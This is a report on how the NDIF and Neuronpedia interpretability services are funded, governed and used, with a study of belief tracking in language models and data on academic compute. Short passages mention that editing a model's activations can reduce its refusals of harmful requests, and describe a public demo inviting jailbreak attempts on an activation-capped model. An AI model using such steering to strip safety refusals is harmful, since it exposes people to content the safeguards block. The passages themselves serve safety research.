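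For example, in a competition connected to NAIRR, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing, NSF planned to make one cooperative agreement and oversee it through a programme office, which could include staff from other agencies. The winner might get more responsibilities later, depending on its performance, NAIRR's priorities and the available funds. NDIF's agreement may have different terms, but NSF probably has more say over NDIF than over an ordinary research project.

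### What the award buys, and what Illinois adds

The award covers the shared computing service, the nnsight library and a nationwide training programme. For the training, Northeastern planned online modules, course materials and workshops around the country, and it works with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges. It also planned to use its own eight US campuses, according to the university's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

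NDIF runs on Delta, an NCSA machine in NSF's separately funded portfolio of supercomputers. HigherGov's entry also lists no planned subawards from Northeastern, and subawards are the usual way for a university to pass part of an award to a partner. NCSA therefore seems to contribute largely in kind, by providing machines, electricity and maintenance staff. NDIF must cost the public more than $9 million, but nobody has published a figure for the additional cost.

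It isn't clear who paid for NDIF's H200 node. Northeastern could have bought the hardware with award 2408455 and installed it at NCSA without making a subaward. NSF supports both partners either way, so a cut to NSF's supercomputing budget could hurt NDIF even if the award were not cut.

Bau's laboratory also has private money. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $1,095,017 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models, after an earlier round of support in November 2022. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. The grant is for Bau's research, not for running NDIF, but it probably helps NDIF indirectly, since students who study large models in his laboratory can test the service and suggest improvements.

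### Who runs NDIF?

Bau is NDIF's director and its principal investigator, the person who answers to NSF for the award. The co-investigators are his Northeastern colleagues Byron Wallace, Arjun Guha, Jonathan Bell and Carla Brodley. NDIF lists only four other staff: the software engineers Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, Michael Ripa and Adam Belfki, and Emma Bortz, who manages outreach. Presumably this group decides which models to keep loaded and whose requests for new models to accept.

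An external advisory board, with 11 members in 2025, advises the team on strategy, researchers' needs and NDIF's impact in different disciplines. NDIF does not say that the board can overrule Bau. Nine members come from universities and two from supercomputing centres: Brett Bode from NCSA and Jonelle Bradshaw de Hernandez from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bode's knowledge of the machines NDIF runs on is useful, but he is less of an outsider than the other members because NCSA supplies those machines. No member works for an AI company.

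### Who can use NDIF's computers?

According to its website, NDIF currently offers "free remote access to large-scale AI models for research," but only to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator.

The two statements are compatible because the rule covers NDIF's computers, not nnsight. A doctoral student in Brazil, for example, could develop an experiment on a small model at home, but would need a collaborator in the US before running it on NDIF's copy of Llama-3.1-405B. The rule also seems to exclude hobbyists in the US who have no research or teaching role.

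NDIF states the rule in the future tense ("will be available"), so it may date from before the service opened, and the team may apply it less strictly now. Users create an account through CILogon, which lets people sign in with their university login. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, users also accept a service agreement and submit a short statement of their plans, and graduate students need a faculty member's support. This listing is secondhand, and the site advises readers to confirm the requirements with the official source.

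A statement of intended use is also a light check against misuse. For instance, a user who can change a model's activations may be able to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The check achieves little for a small open-weight model, because the user could download the weights and do the same thing on a rented GPU. It matters more for the largest models, which few people can run themselves.

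### How Neuronpedia got started

Johnny Lin launched Neuronpedia in 2023 with a three-month grant. This grant was probably the $25,000 he mentioned that year on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. Another user had congratulated him on a grant from "EV", which most likely means the charity Effective Ventures. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to reduce risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future, was then legally part of Effective Ventures.

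Austin Chen of Manifund added $2,500 from a discretionary budget. Chen called it a retroactive grant for work Lin had already done, and estimated that three or four weeks of engineering of this quality would cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Manifund's page *Johnny Lin* lists Lin's transactions and shows no other donation to the project.

By 9 February 2024 this money had run out and Lin was paying for the site himself. He asked for $250,000 to keep it going for a year and gave a rough budget:

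| Item | Cost | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month | $60,000–84,000 |

Computing would have taken less than a quarter of this money. Most of the rest would have supported Lin, who reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design, support and fundraising himself. At the time he was running only GPT-2 Small, on ordinary processors, and he warned that costs would rise very quickly once larger models needed GPUs. He thought $250,000 was close to the minimum and $500,000 would be ideal.

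LTFF then funded Neuronpedia for a year. The fund's payout report for the period, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), doesn't list the amount. The fund paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants over those 11 months, an average of about $38,000, so a grant of the full $250,000 would have been unusually large.

Zhang and colleagues also report that LTFF had raised its bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability, Neuronpedia's branch of the field, because other funders and employers were now interested in it. They describe the change as mild to moderate, but it meant that Neuronpedia would probably have to look for other funding as it grew.

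### The later donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the largest published sum, a recommended $133,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to Decode Research, Neuronpedia's parent organisation. The money was for general support, so Decode could spend it as it liked.

Twelve people advised Tallinn in that round. Each estimated how valuable more funding would be for each applicant, and software used the estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Tallinn could then adjust the result. Of Decode's $133,000, the main group of six advisers recommended $86,000, and the other $47,000 came from a simulated adviser whose estimates were the average of all twelve. Two smaller groups, which focused on fairness and freedom, recommended nothing for Decode. The fund warns that some recommended grants may never happen, but Lin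 thanked the fund in March 2025, so at least some of the money probably arrived.

Decode Research also applied on Manifund for a grant to make feature pages for Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Decode planned 40 million pages with automatic labels and had finished about 20% of them. Lin expected to spend the whole grant on computing.

Neuronpedia now lists its supporters as Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, LTFF, AISTOF, Anthropic, Manifund "and others", without amounts. AISTOF is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, another private funder of AI safety work. Anthropic is a more recent name on the list. Lin didn't include it among the supporters he thanked in March 2025, although he did thank OpenAI's former Superalignment team.

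The published amounts add up to only $160,500. The true total must be much higher, since Lin's minimum budget for one year was $250,000 and Decode had three people (Lin, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges) by the time of the Gemma Scope project. Small donations don't appear to contribute much. The project's donation page shows only one donor, David Chanin, who trained many of the site's SAEs.

Neuronpedia's donors are also less independent of one another than they appear. Open Philanthropy had matched other donors' gifts to LTFF two to one, up to a limit that LTFF reached. The $133,000 recommendation for Decode came in the same round as a $90,000 recommendation for Manifund. If Open Philanthropy or Tallinn lost interest in AI safety, several of Neuronpedia's funding sources could shrink at once. Since August 2023, LTFF has tried to reduce its part of this problem by distancing itself from Open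 Philanthropy.

### What kind of organisation is Decode Research?

Decode Research appears to be a project within a charity and to have no charitable status of its own. Its donation page, *Decode*, lists Ashgro Inc. as its host, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Ashgro as the charity that receives money for Decode.

Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor. It accepts donations for projects that aren't charities themselves and handles the legal and financial paperwork. The sponsor is normally legally responsible for the money, while the project's staff decide what to work on. This suits a very small team, because Lin doesn't have to set up and run a charity.

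This arrangement makes Neuronpedia's finances hard to follow, however. US charities file public annual tax returns, but Ashgro was also the receiving charity for Apart Research, Timaeus and AI Safety Info in the same funding round, so readers would learn little from a combined return about what Neuronpedia costs or how much Anthropic contributes.

Neither Neuronpedia's home page nor the donation page lists a board for Decode Research. Lin and a few collaborators seem to choose what to build. Outsiders can request features and contribute code on GitHub. Lin said in 2025 that his team would still do most of the work in collaborations for the near future.

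| | NDIF | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | NSF | Private foundations and donors, including Anthropic |
| Largest published sum | $9 million over four years | $133,000 in 2024 |
| Legal home | Northeastern University | Decode Research, hosted by Ashgro |
| Who runs it | Bau, four co-investigators and a small staff | Lin and a few collaborators |
| Advisory board | 11 named members | None named |
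| Who can use it online | Researchers and educators with a US link | Anyone |
| End of current funding | 30 April 2028 | Not published |

NDIF is formally more accountable than Neuronpedia, because anyone can look up its award, what the money is for and who its advisers are. But Neuronpedia is open to more people, and its users don't need an American collaborator. People who host their own copies of Neuronpedia can make them public or private.

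### Laboratories that supply both money and research

Anthropic donates to Neuronpedia and supplies many of the methods on the site. Five of the nine releases featured on Neuronpedia's home page come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and two come from Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia has announced a series of such collaborations on its blog, starting with the circuit tracer in June 2025.

This could affect the site even if neither company asks for anything. If a small team spends several weeks building an interface for Anthropic's newest method, it has less time for a university group's method, and visitors may learn only about Anthropic's.

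The Gemma Scope grant shows how close the connections can be. Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, suggested that Decode apply on Manifund and said he expected to provide at least part of the money. Lin's application was very short at first. Google DeepMind had not asked him to withhold information from funders, but he worried that it might not want him to reveal details. The omission was small, and after Chen asked for more openness, Lin quickly added the plans and links, pointing out that the project was already public.

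There is no evidence that a laboratory has stopped Neuronpedia from publishing something unwelcome. The site hosts material from AxBench, the benchmark on which features from Google DeepMind's own SAEs did badly. The other 26 releases come mostly from independent researchers, universities and smaller organisations. Featuring work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind is also a reasonable way to offer new methods quickly, since both have large interpretability teams.

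Anthropic's influence would be easier to judge if Neuronpedia published the size of the company's donation. Lin could risk annoying Anthropic if it covers 5% of the budget, but he might hesitate if it covers half.

NDIF doesn't list any AI company as a funder, but it relies on companies to release their weights, and it can do nothing if Meta or DeepSeek keeps its next model closed. Neuronpedia also relies on companies for models, and it relies on them for methods too, because some of its best-known tools began as research inside Anthropic.

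### Could NSF stop paying early?

NSF has ended a similar agreement at the same university, Northeastern. According to HigherGov, cooperative agreement 2119930 was due to run until 31 July 2026 but ended on 2 May 2025. NSF had committed $8.95 million to it, nearly as much as NDIF's full award. The agreement is on the list of terminations kept by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

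So a large award or a cooperative agreement doesn't protect a project from termination. But the projects NSF terminated that spring were mostly about diversity and misinformation, so they are weak evidence about an AI computing service. HigherGov still listed NDIF's award as ongoing in August 2025, three months after the other agreement ended.

The political case for NDIF has also had to change. When NSF announced the award, its programme director for NDIF, Eleni Miltsakaki, said the project matched the goals of the White House's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. NSF's other argument, that the project would help American researchers understand the most important AI systems, fits the current administration's priorities better. NCSA's director, William Gropp, likewise presented the partnership as a way to maintain US scientific leadership.

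NDIF also depends on NSF's overall budget, which the White House asked Congress to cut by more than half for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress rejected most of the cut. A cut that large would probably have delayed new awards before affecting those NSF had already largely paid for, so NDIF is fairly unlikely to end early. Its renewal in 2028 is at greater risk.

### What happens after April 2028?

No successor award for NDIF is public yet. A doctoral student who starts a five-year project around Llama-3.1-405B in autumn 2026 would have less than two years of guaranteed service. NSF sometimes lets a project spend leftover money after its end date. That might keep the servers running for a few more months, but it wouldn't pay the engineers for long.

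NSF sometimes turns a temporary project into a lasting one. In 2026 it funded the National Science Data Fabric, led by the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to go from a pilot to a national service that connects researchers with scientific data. The award was part of an $83 million investment in data systems. This is an encouraging precedent for NDIF, which also describes itself as a national fabric, but keeping very large models in GPU memory involves different running costs. NDIF will also have to show that enough researchers use it, and that NSF couldn't serve them more cheaply with ordinary supercomputer time.

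Neuronpedia has no such publicly known deadline. Its donors can decide each year whether to continue, and Lin has already had to pay for it once when they stopped funding it. But its early costs were low enough for one person to cover briefly, which would be impossible with NDIF.

### Few people, and one large supplier

Both services would have trouble if one or two people left. NDIF's three software engineers maintain nnsight, the servers and the connections to other software. If Fiotto-Kaufman left, the other two would have to take over a system that requires knowledge of PyTorch, supercomputers and the internals of many models. Northeastern would still be responsible for the award and could hire a replacement.

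Neuronpedia depends even more on Lin, who created the site and built its current engine. The team took more than three months to publish an update in autumn 2025 and joked about the delay in the title. It has published updates in most months of 2026, so the service is active, but the earlier gap suggests the team had little spare time.

Both services also rely on Hugging Face, where nnsight gets its model configurations. According to Hugging Face's *Neuronpedia*, Neuronpedia's account there holds 35 models, including some natural language autoencoders. In September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it is buying Hugging Face.

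NVIDIA has a good reason to keep open models easy to download, because people who run them usually need its chips. A change in fees, download limits or account rules is more likely than a shutdown. Both teams could respond by keeping copies of the files elsewhere, where the licences allow. Neuronpedia is already partly protected because it distributes its own feature data through a separate public store.

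### What users could keep

Open licences reduce most of these risks, though by different amounts. If NDIF closed, universities with their own clusters could run its server code, and researchers with one or two GPUs could keep using nnsight to study small models. Those researchers would lose access to large models, because the free code doesn't come with the GPUs needed to run them.

Much more of Neuronpedia would survive. Its code and data are under the MIT licence, and Lin says a user can set up a private copy in a few clicks. With the public data, another group could restore search and feature pages without repeating the original computation. The site is built in separate parts, so the group could, for example, keep the web pages and connect a different server to run the models.

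Somebody would still have to maintain the copy. When he released the code, Lin said the biggest risk was that its documentation and structure might not be good enough for others to use it. He planned to improve both, along with automatic tests. A laboratory that relies on Neuronpedia could check his progress by setting up its own copy now, while the people who wrote the code can still answer questions.

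## Who uses them, and what have they found?

When its NSF award runs out in 2028, NDIF will need evidence that researchers use it. So far it has mostly published counts of papers. In April 2026 it listed 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF", while on its home page it claimed over 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. By June it had raised its count of papers to over 110.

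The higher total more likely comes from a wider search than from use tripling in two months. In April, NDIF's programmers were working on an automated tool to find papers "citing or using" NDIF or nnsight, according to NDIF's GitHub page.

### Citing nnsight, running nnsight and using NDIF

These totals can mix three activities. A researcher can cite nnsight without running it, for example in a paper about a competing tool, or run it on their own GPUs. Only researchers who send jobs to NDIF's machines use the shared GPUs.

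Citations don't show whether researchers used the library or the service, because NDIF asks people to cite the same paper for both. NDIF also asks authors to email the team about their work, which could produce a more exact list, but only if they remember to do it.

Neuronpedia, for example, used the nnsight library heavily to run models, but it ran them on its own inference servers, so this use doesn't show that anyone needed NDIF's computers.

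The other public figures are even less direct.

| Figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Members of NDIF's Discord chat server | over 1,200 | People who joined, whether or not they ever ran an experiment |
| GitHub stars for nnsight | 891 | People who bookmarked the library's code |
| GitHub stars for the NDIF server | 44 | People who bookmarked the code for hosting their own NDIF |
| GitHub stars for Neuronpedia | 794 | People who bookmarked the website's code |

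The star counts are from April 2026. They are a poor measure of how many people use Neuronpedia or NDIF, since nobody needs Neuronpedia's code or NDIF's server code to use the services. The 44 stars for NDIF's server code therefore don't mean that few people use NDIF.

NDIF's home page has no figures for jobs, registered users or uptime, and Neuronpedia's has none for traffic. Neuronpedia's blog does have 2025 counts of the circuit graphs users made, which show how quickly interest in a new tool can fade. Users made over 300 graphs a day in the first two weeks, but only about 40 a day from then until early August.

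Other research computing programmes publish much more usage data. ACCESS, which gives US researchers time on supercomputers, had 58,952 users with an allocation by June 2026, according to ACCESS's *Impact* (2026). In a typical month, a little over 4,000 researchers run about 2.5 million jobs. That is only about 7% of the people with an allocation, so a count of NDIF accounts would be a poor measure of active users.

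*NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 NSF article on the federal computing programme, describes what several other projects have found, but says only that researchers "will be able to" use NDIF to explore models' internal computations. NSF may have reused an old description, since NDIF was already available by then.

### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Individual papers are more informative when they report where each experiment ran. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) do this for most of their work in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied how language models answer questions about a character's beliefs, which may be false. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think theory of mind.

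In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. Other versions add a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla, so the right answer about the cup is "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues built the stories from 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents, so that they could change one part and keep the rest the same. They tested 15 models, each on ten sets of 100 stories. The table gives the average accuracy for seven of the models.

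| Model | Characters can't see each other | Story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Larger models tended to score higher, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well above two larger ones. Prakash and colleagues then studied the only three models that scored above 80% in both conditions: Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B.

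They conclude that the models solve the task with two look-ups, which they call lookbacks. As a model processes the story, it marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer" it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle, next to a mark that means "first drink". When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention then finds the place in the story with matching marks and brings back "first drink". The second look-up uses "first drink" to fetch the word "beer".

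The model matches the two sets of marks using the attention score $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$. The marks from the question are in $x_i$, at the end of the prompt, and the stored marks are in $x_j$, at the drink. Training has set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that the score is high when the marks agree. This arrangement makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because the question comes after the facts. The model labels the facts as it reads them and retrieves the right one later.

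### The test that gave "beer"

The most convincing evidence comes from activation patching with two stories. In one story, the correct answer is the second drink, coffee. The other story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, and its correct answer is the first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream of the prompt's last token, a colon, from the tea story into the same position in the coffee story.

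If the colon already holds the answer, the model should now output "tea". But if it holds only the mark for "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the coffee story and output "beer". "Beer" isn't the right answer to either story, so that output would be hard to explain without a mark like this.

In Llama-3-70B, copying at any layer between 34 and 52 produced "beer". Copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to fetch the actual word between layers 52 and 56. Similar tests located the earlier steps, the first of which marks the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.

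The explanation is less complete for stories where one character can see the other. The model seems to use another lookback to bring in information about the character being watched. Prakash and colleagues suspect this information is the mark for that character, but can't confirm it because each story has only two characters.

### What NDIF added

Prakash and colleagues used nnsight for all three models, but ran Llama-3-70B on two 80 GB A100 GPUs, which many university laboratories have. They ran Llama-3.1-405B on NDIF in 8-bit form, which would still have needed at least six such GPUs. They report in one part of the paper that they ran Qwen2.5-14B locally, and in another that they ran it on NDIF. So even within a single paper, it can be hard to tell whether an experiment used NDIF or only nnsight.

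The main experiments are on the 70-billion-parameter model. NDIF let the team check whether the same mechanism appears in a model nearly six times as large, and they report that it does. This check is useful because a result from one model might be an accident of its training, but it does not show that NDIF was essential for finding the mechanism.

The evidence from the largest model is also coarser. For Llama-3-70B, the team learned which directions in the residual stream to copy and left the rest alone, which showed that many of the effects depend on a small part of the stream. They skipped this step for Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B because of "computational constraints", so access to a loaded copy didn't remove every limit.

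There are also good reasons not to read too much into the word "belief". The prompt spells out the rules, including when a character forms a belief and when to answer "unknown". If the characters can't see each other, a model could answer by tracking who filled what, without representing belief at all. Stories in which one character watches another are a better test, but the explanation is incomplete for those stories. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of human-like thought.

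The mechanism may not extend far beyond these stories. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B appeared to follow similar steps but stored the information in different directions. When the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models still succeeded if nobody could see anyone else, but none was reliable if the story stated who could see whom. The patching experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain the failures.

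### A trial with 16 European researchers

Better usage data comes from a separate service that runs NDIF's software. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They set it up in cooperation with the NDIF team, but its jobs ran on the university's own server. Participants wrote experiments in nnsight, as they would for NDIF.

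Heithoff and colleagues advertised by email and on Discord, and 29 researchers applied. They accepted 16 from seven countries: the UK, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. Applicants had to be doing interpretability research, and the team favoured people who had clear expertise and needed a lot of computing power.

The server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each. Five of them held a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, two held an 8-billion-parameter one, and one held GPT-2 Small. Because two models couldn't share a GPU, much of the memory was wasted. At 16 bits, the weights of all three models take up about 157 GB of the 384 GB available.

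Use grew slowly, then rose sharply near the end, with more than 700 requests on one day in the final week. If all 16 participants were active that day, they averaged about 44 requests each. Hundreds of requests a day can come from a very small group, so a job count from NDIF would mean little without a count of users. Some of the requests may also have gone to GPT-2 Small, which runs on an ordinary laptop.

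Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. Participants also trained linear probes and worked with sparse autoencoders and circuits. On a five-point scale, they rated the service an average of 4.2 for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. They particularly liked being able to change a model's activations without powerful hardware of their own, and many preferred nnsight to TransformerLens for this reason.

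The main complaints were slow downloads of activations and occasional interruptions. Models split over several GPUs sometimes crashed. The server completed most requests, but Heithoff and colleagues' description of the platform as stable throughout seems generous given the crashes and freezes they report.

The trial is decent evidence that some European researchers wanted such a service and could use it. It can't show how many beginners would want one, because the selection criteria excluded them. Enthusiastic volunteers with free GPUs are also likely to give high ratings.

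### Who contributes to Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia doesn't publish a breakdown of its visitors, but it names the people and organisations behind most of its releases, which are the sets of features and tools on the site. The table sorts the 35 releases that Neuronpedia lists.

| Contributor | Releases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Named individuals and small teams | 14 | David Chanin, Adam Karvonen, Andy Arditi |
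| AI companies and their fellows | 12 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire |
| University groups | 5 | OpenMOSS at Fudan, Stanford NLP, MIT Media Lab |
| Other research organisations | 2 | EleutherAI, Apollo Research |
| Anonymous | 2 | Papers under peer review |

Half of the releases by individuals come from two people close to the site, so this group is weaker evidence of wide participation than it appears. Chanin made five and Joseph Bloom made two, and both have worked on Neuronpedia or SAELens at Decode Research. The site often gives a name without an employer, so some of the other individuals probably work at universities or companies.

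Companies use Neuronpedia partly to let other people try their methods. For example, Anthropic fellows developed the Assistant Axis, a direction in a chat model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its normal role as a helpful assistant. Their method, activation capping, limits how far the activations can move along this direction, to keep the model from drifting out of that role.

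In January 2026 Neuronpedia released a demonstration that lets visitors compare the normal Llama 70B with the capped version. Visitors can replay prepared conversations or write their own, then share the results. According to Chanin and colleagues, the capped model is less likely to give harmful or sycophantic replies and is harder to jailbreak, which means using a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. They invited people to attack it and warned that it was "not unbreakable".

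Anthropic's fellows supplied the method for this demonstration, and Neuronpedia supplied the running model and the interface, so visitors can try the method without their own copy of the model. Chanin and colleagues give example conversations but no success rate, so the demonstration is useful for finding failures but gives little basis for estimating how often they happen.

Smaller projects publish their features on Neuronpedia. Arditi's *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models* has its own release there, so readers can look up the features themselves. The MIT Media Lab's Drift Calibrator is a more unusual addition. Neuronpedia labels it as research on user interfaces and announced it in October 2026 as a "community collaboration". This suggests the site has started to attract people who study how to present a model's internals, as well as people who study the internals.

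Other researchers use Neuronpedia mainly as a source of data. AxBench and the reply to it both took labels from the site instead of generating thousands of descriptions. Some of the most useful research using Neuronpedia has been about the weaknesses of its labels.

### Workshops and tutorials

NDIF's training programme is meant to reach people who aren't yet in the field. NDIF's *Get Involved* advertises a workshop where undergraduate and graduate students learn to change the internal computations of large language models on shared GPUs. The team also says it runs regular workshops, free for researchers, that take people from no experience to a first remote experiment.

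The tutorials often have students repeat a published result. In July 2025, NDIF announced a series of "mini paper" tutorials, starting with one that reproduces the main figures of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a paper by Róbert Csordás and others (NDIF, 2025). Students can run the code in Google Colab, a service for running Python in a web browser. This is a sensible way to teach the subject, because beginners often make mistakes in their first experiments and can check their results against the published figures.

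The Public Interest Technology University Network, NDIF's partner in the training programme, also helps NDIF support its users. NDIF doesn't say how many of the network's 63 members have held a workshop or taught a class with its tools, how many people attended, or what participants did afterwards.

NSF reports that NAIRR has supported 6,000 students and over 600 research teams since 2024. Those totals cover the whole programme, including projects on crop pests and cancer treatment, so they don't show how many people use NDIF.

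The European trial shows what a small service can learn by asking its users. Heithoff and colleagues gave participants notebooks that introduced the system and worked through two examples, one on gender bias in a model's output and another on neurons related to "protective instinct". They asked for feedback halfway through and made changes. NDIF could collect similar ratings from students, who are a harder audience than experienced researchers.

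Neuronpedia's users need less teaching, since they can open a feature page without writing code. Lin describes it as "interpretability tools for absolutely everyone". Its blog also advertised a fellowship in August 2025, a more direct way to bring someone into the field.

### New people, or the same people with better tools?

The belief study came from a team with close ties to NDIF. Three of its eight members (Prakash, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Bau) had also co-written the nnsight paper with Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, and Bau directs NDIF. Six of the eight share one affiliation, and the paper's contact address is at Northeastern. The acknowledgements list NDIF's NSF award among the sources of support. The team already had two A100s and could have asked a colleague how to use the service.

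This work is weak evidence that NDIF opens the field to others. A study of Llama-3.1-405B from a small college with no GPUs and no connection to Northeastern would be much stronger evidence. The existing work is no less valuable for this, and a new scientific instrument often gets its first results from the people who built it.

The participants in the European trial already knew how to do interpretability research, and the team chose them partly because their projects needed more computing. A service like this can help such researchers quickly, because hardware is the main thing they lack. Beginners also need a research question, some knowledge of transformers and someone to point out their mistakes, which free GPUs don't provide.

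NDIF is also looking for users with research skills from other fields. *NDIF*, the abstract written for neuroscientists, says that most studies of artificial neural networks use small models because computing power is limited. Neuroscientists already know how to design experiments that record and disturb activity, so learning nnsight may be the smaller part of the work.

Counts of papers probably understate how many new people the services reach. A student who learns activation patching in a workshop may never publish anything, or may publish years later using different software. Comparing features on Neuronpedia produces no citation. Counts also overstate the services' effect when researchers could have done the same work on their own GPUs, as Prakash and colleagues did for most of theirs.

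## How wide is the compute gap?

The compute gap is the difference between the computing resources academic researchers can use and those of frontier laboratories. Its size depends heavily on the measure. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 is only about 1.5 times as large as the largest model on NDIF, but four technology companies plan to invest about 320,000 times as much in 2026 as NDIF's award provides in an average year. It also isn't obvious how much researchers lack without shared services, since Prakash and colleagues did most of their work on two GPUs of their own.

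### Which models do interpretability papers study?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at which models researchers had studied. They began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 interpretability survey by Javier Ferrando and others. They excluded works from before 2019, works without experiments, and papers that used only closed models, custom models or networks other than transformers. After these exclusions, 184 papers remained.

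For each paper, the team took the largest model by parameter count and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The scores came from an archived Hugging Face leaderboard and the website Papers with Code. A few models, mostly older ones like BERT, had no score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size.

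In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight models were available. The size gap also grew. In 2019–2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. But a lack of GPUs can't fully explain the 60.6%, because some models above the 40% line are easy to run. Mistral 7B, for example, came out in September 2023, scores about 60% and fits on one research GPU. Many researchers probably chose older models because the tools, tutorials and earlier results were all about them.

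The survey also has limits. All the papers come from one reference list, which probably favours well-known work and stops in early 2024. The field has grown quickly since then. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025 alone, after 3.7-fold growth. MMLU is also out of date, because the best models now score so near the maximum that it hardly separates them. The people who did the survey were building NDIF, so they had a reason to look for a gap, though they published their data and code.

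Nobody seems to have repeated the count with newer papers, but Neuronpedia's list of models is a rough substitute. In October 2026 it had about 40 models, with a median size of about 8 billion parameters. About two thirds had 9 billion or fewer. The list shows which models people have made features and tools for, not which ones they write papers about, but it suggests that small models are still the usual choice.

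Researchers who use small models aren't always short of compute. *What Survives Distillation* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. A small pair is a sensible place to start studying distillation, and a trillion-parameter model would slow the work without an obvious benefit.

### How many GPUs do academics have?

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type, and 85% had no budget for renting GPUs from cloud companies. Also, 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't run one job across several nodes, so it can't load the largest models however many GPUs it has.

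The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, and about 60% of the respondents were PhD students. Their access to compute varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Larger studies give similar numbers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined about 5,900 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, all on large general-purpose models, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median was four GPUs per paper. The mean was 46, because a few projects used a huge number.

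Published figures probably understate what projects need. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number the first author told them was used. The first author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper.

The most recent data come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. The median peak speed of a paper's hardware rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. An A100's peak speed is about 310 trillion, so the median paper in 2025 used the equivalent of four A100s.

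Papers with industry authors reported only 85% more computing capability than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. But conference papers are a poor guide to what companies own, because just 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, the measure leaves out Google's own TPU chips, and companies don't publish much of their largest work at these conferences.

Four A100s with 80 GB each can hold Llama-3.1-70B at 16 bits, but not Llama-3.1-405B, even at 8 bits. So a typical academic group's hardware falls short somewhere between those two sizes. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, says that running or fine-tuning an existing model usually takes four to eight H100s, and that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Many academics therefore have roughly the right number of GPUs, but of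 an older type.

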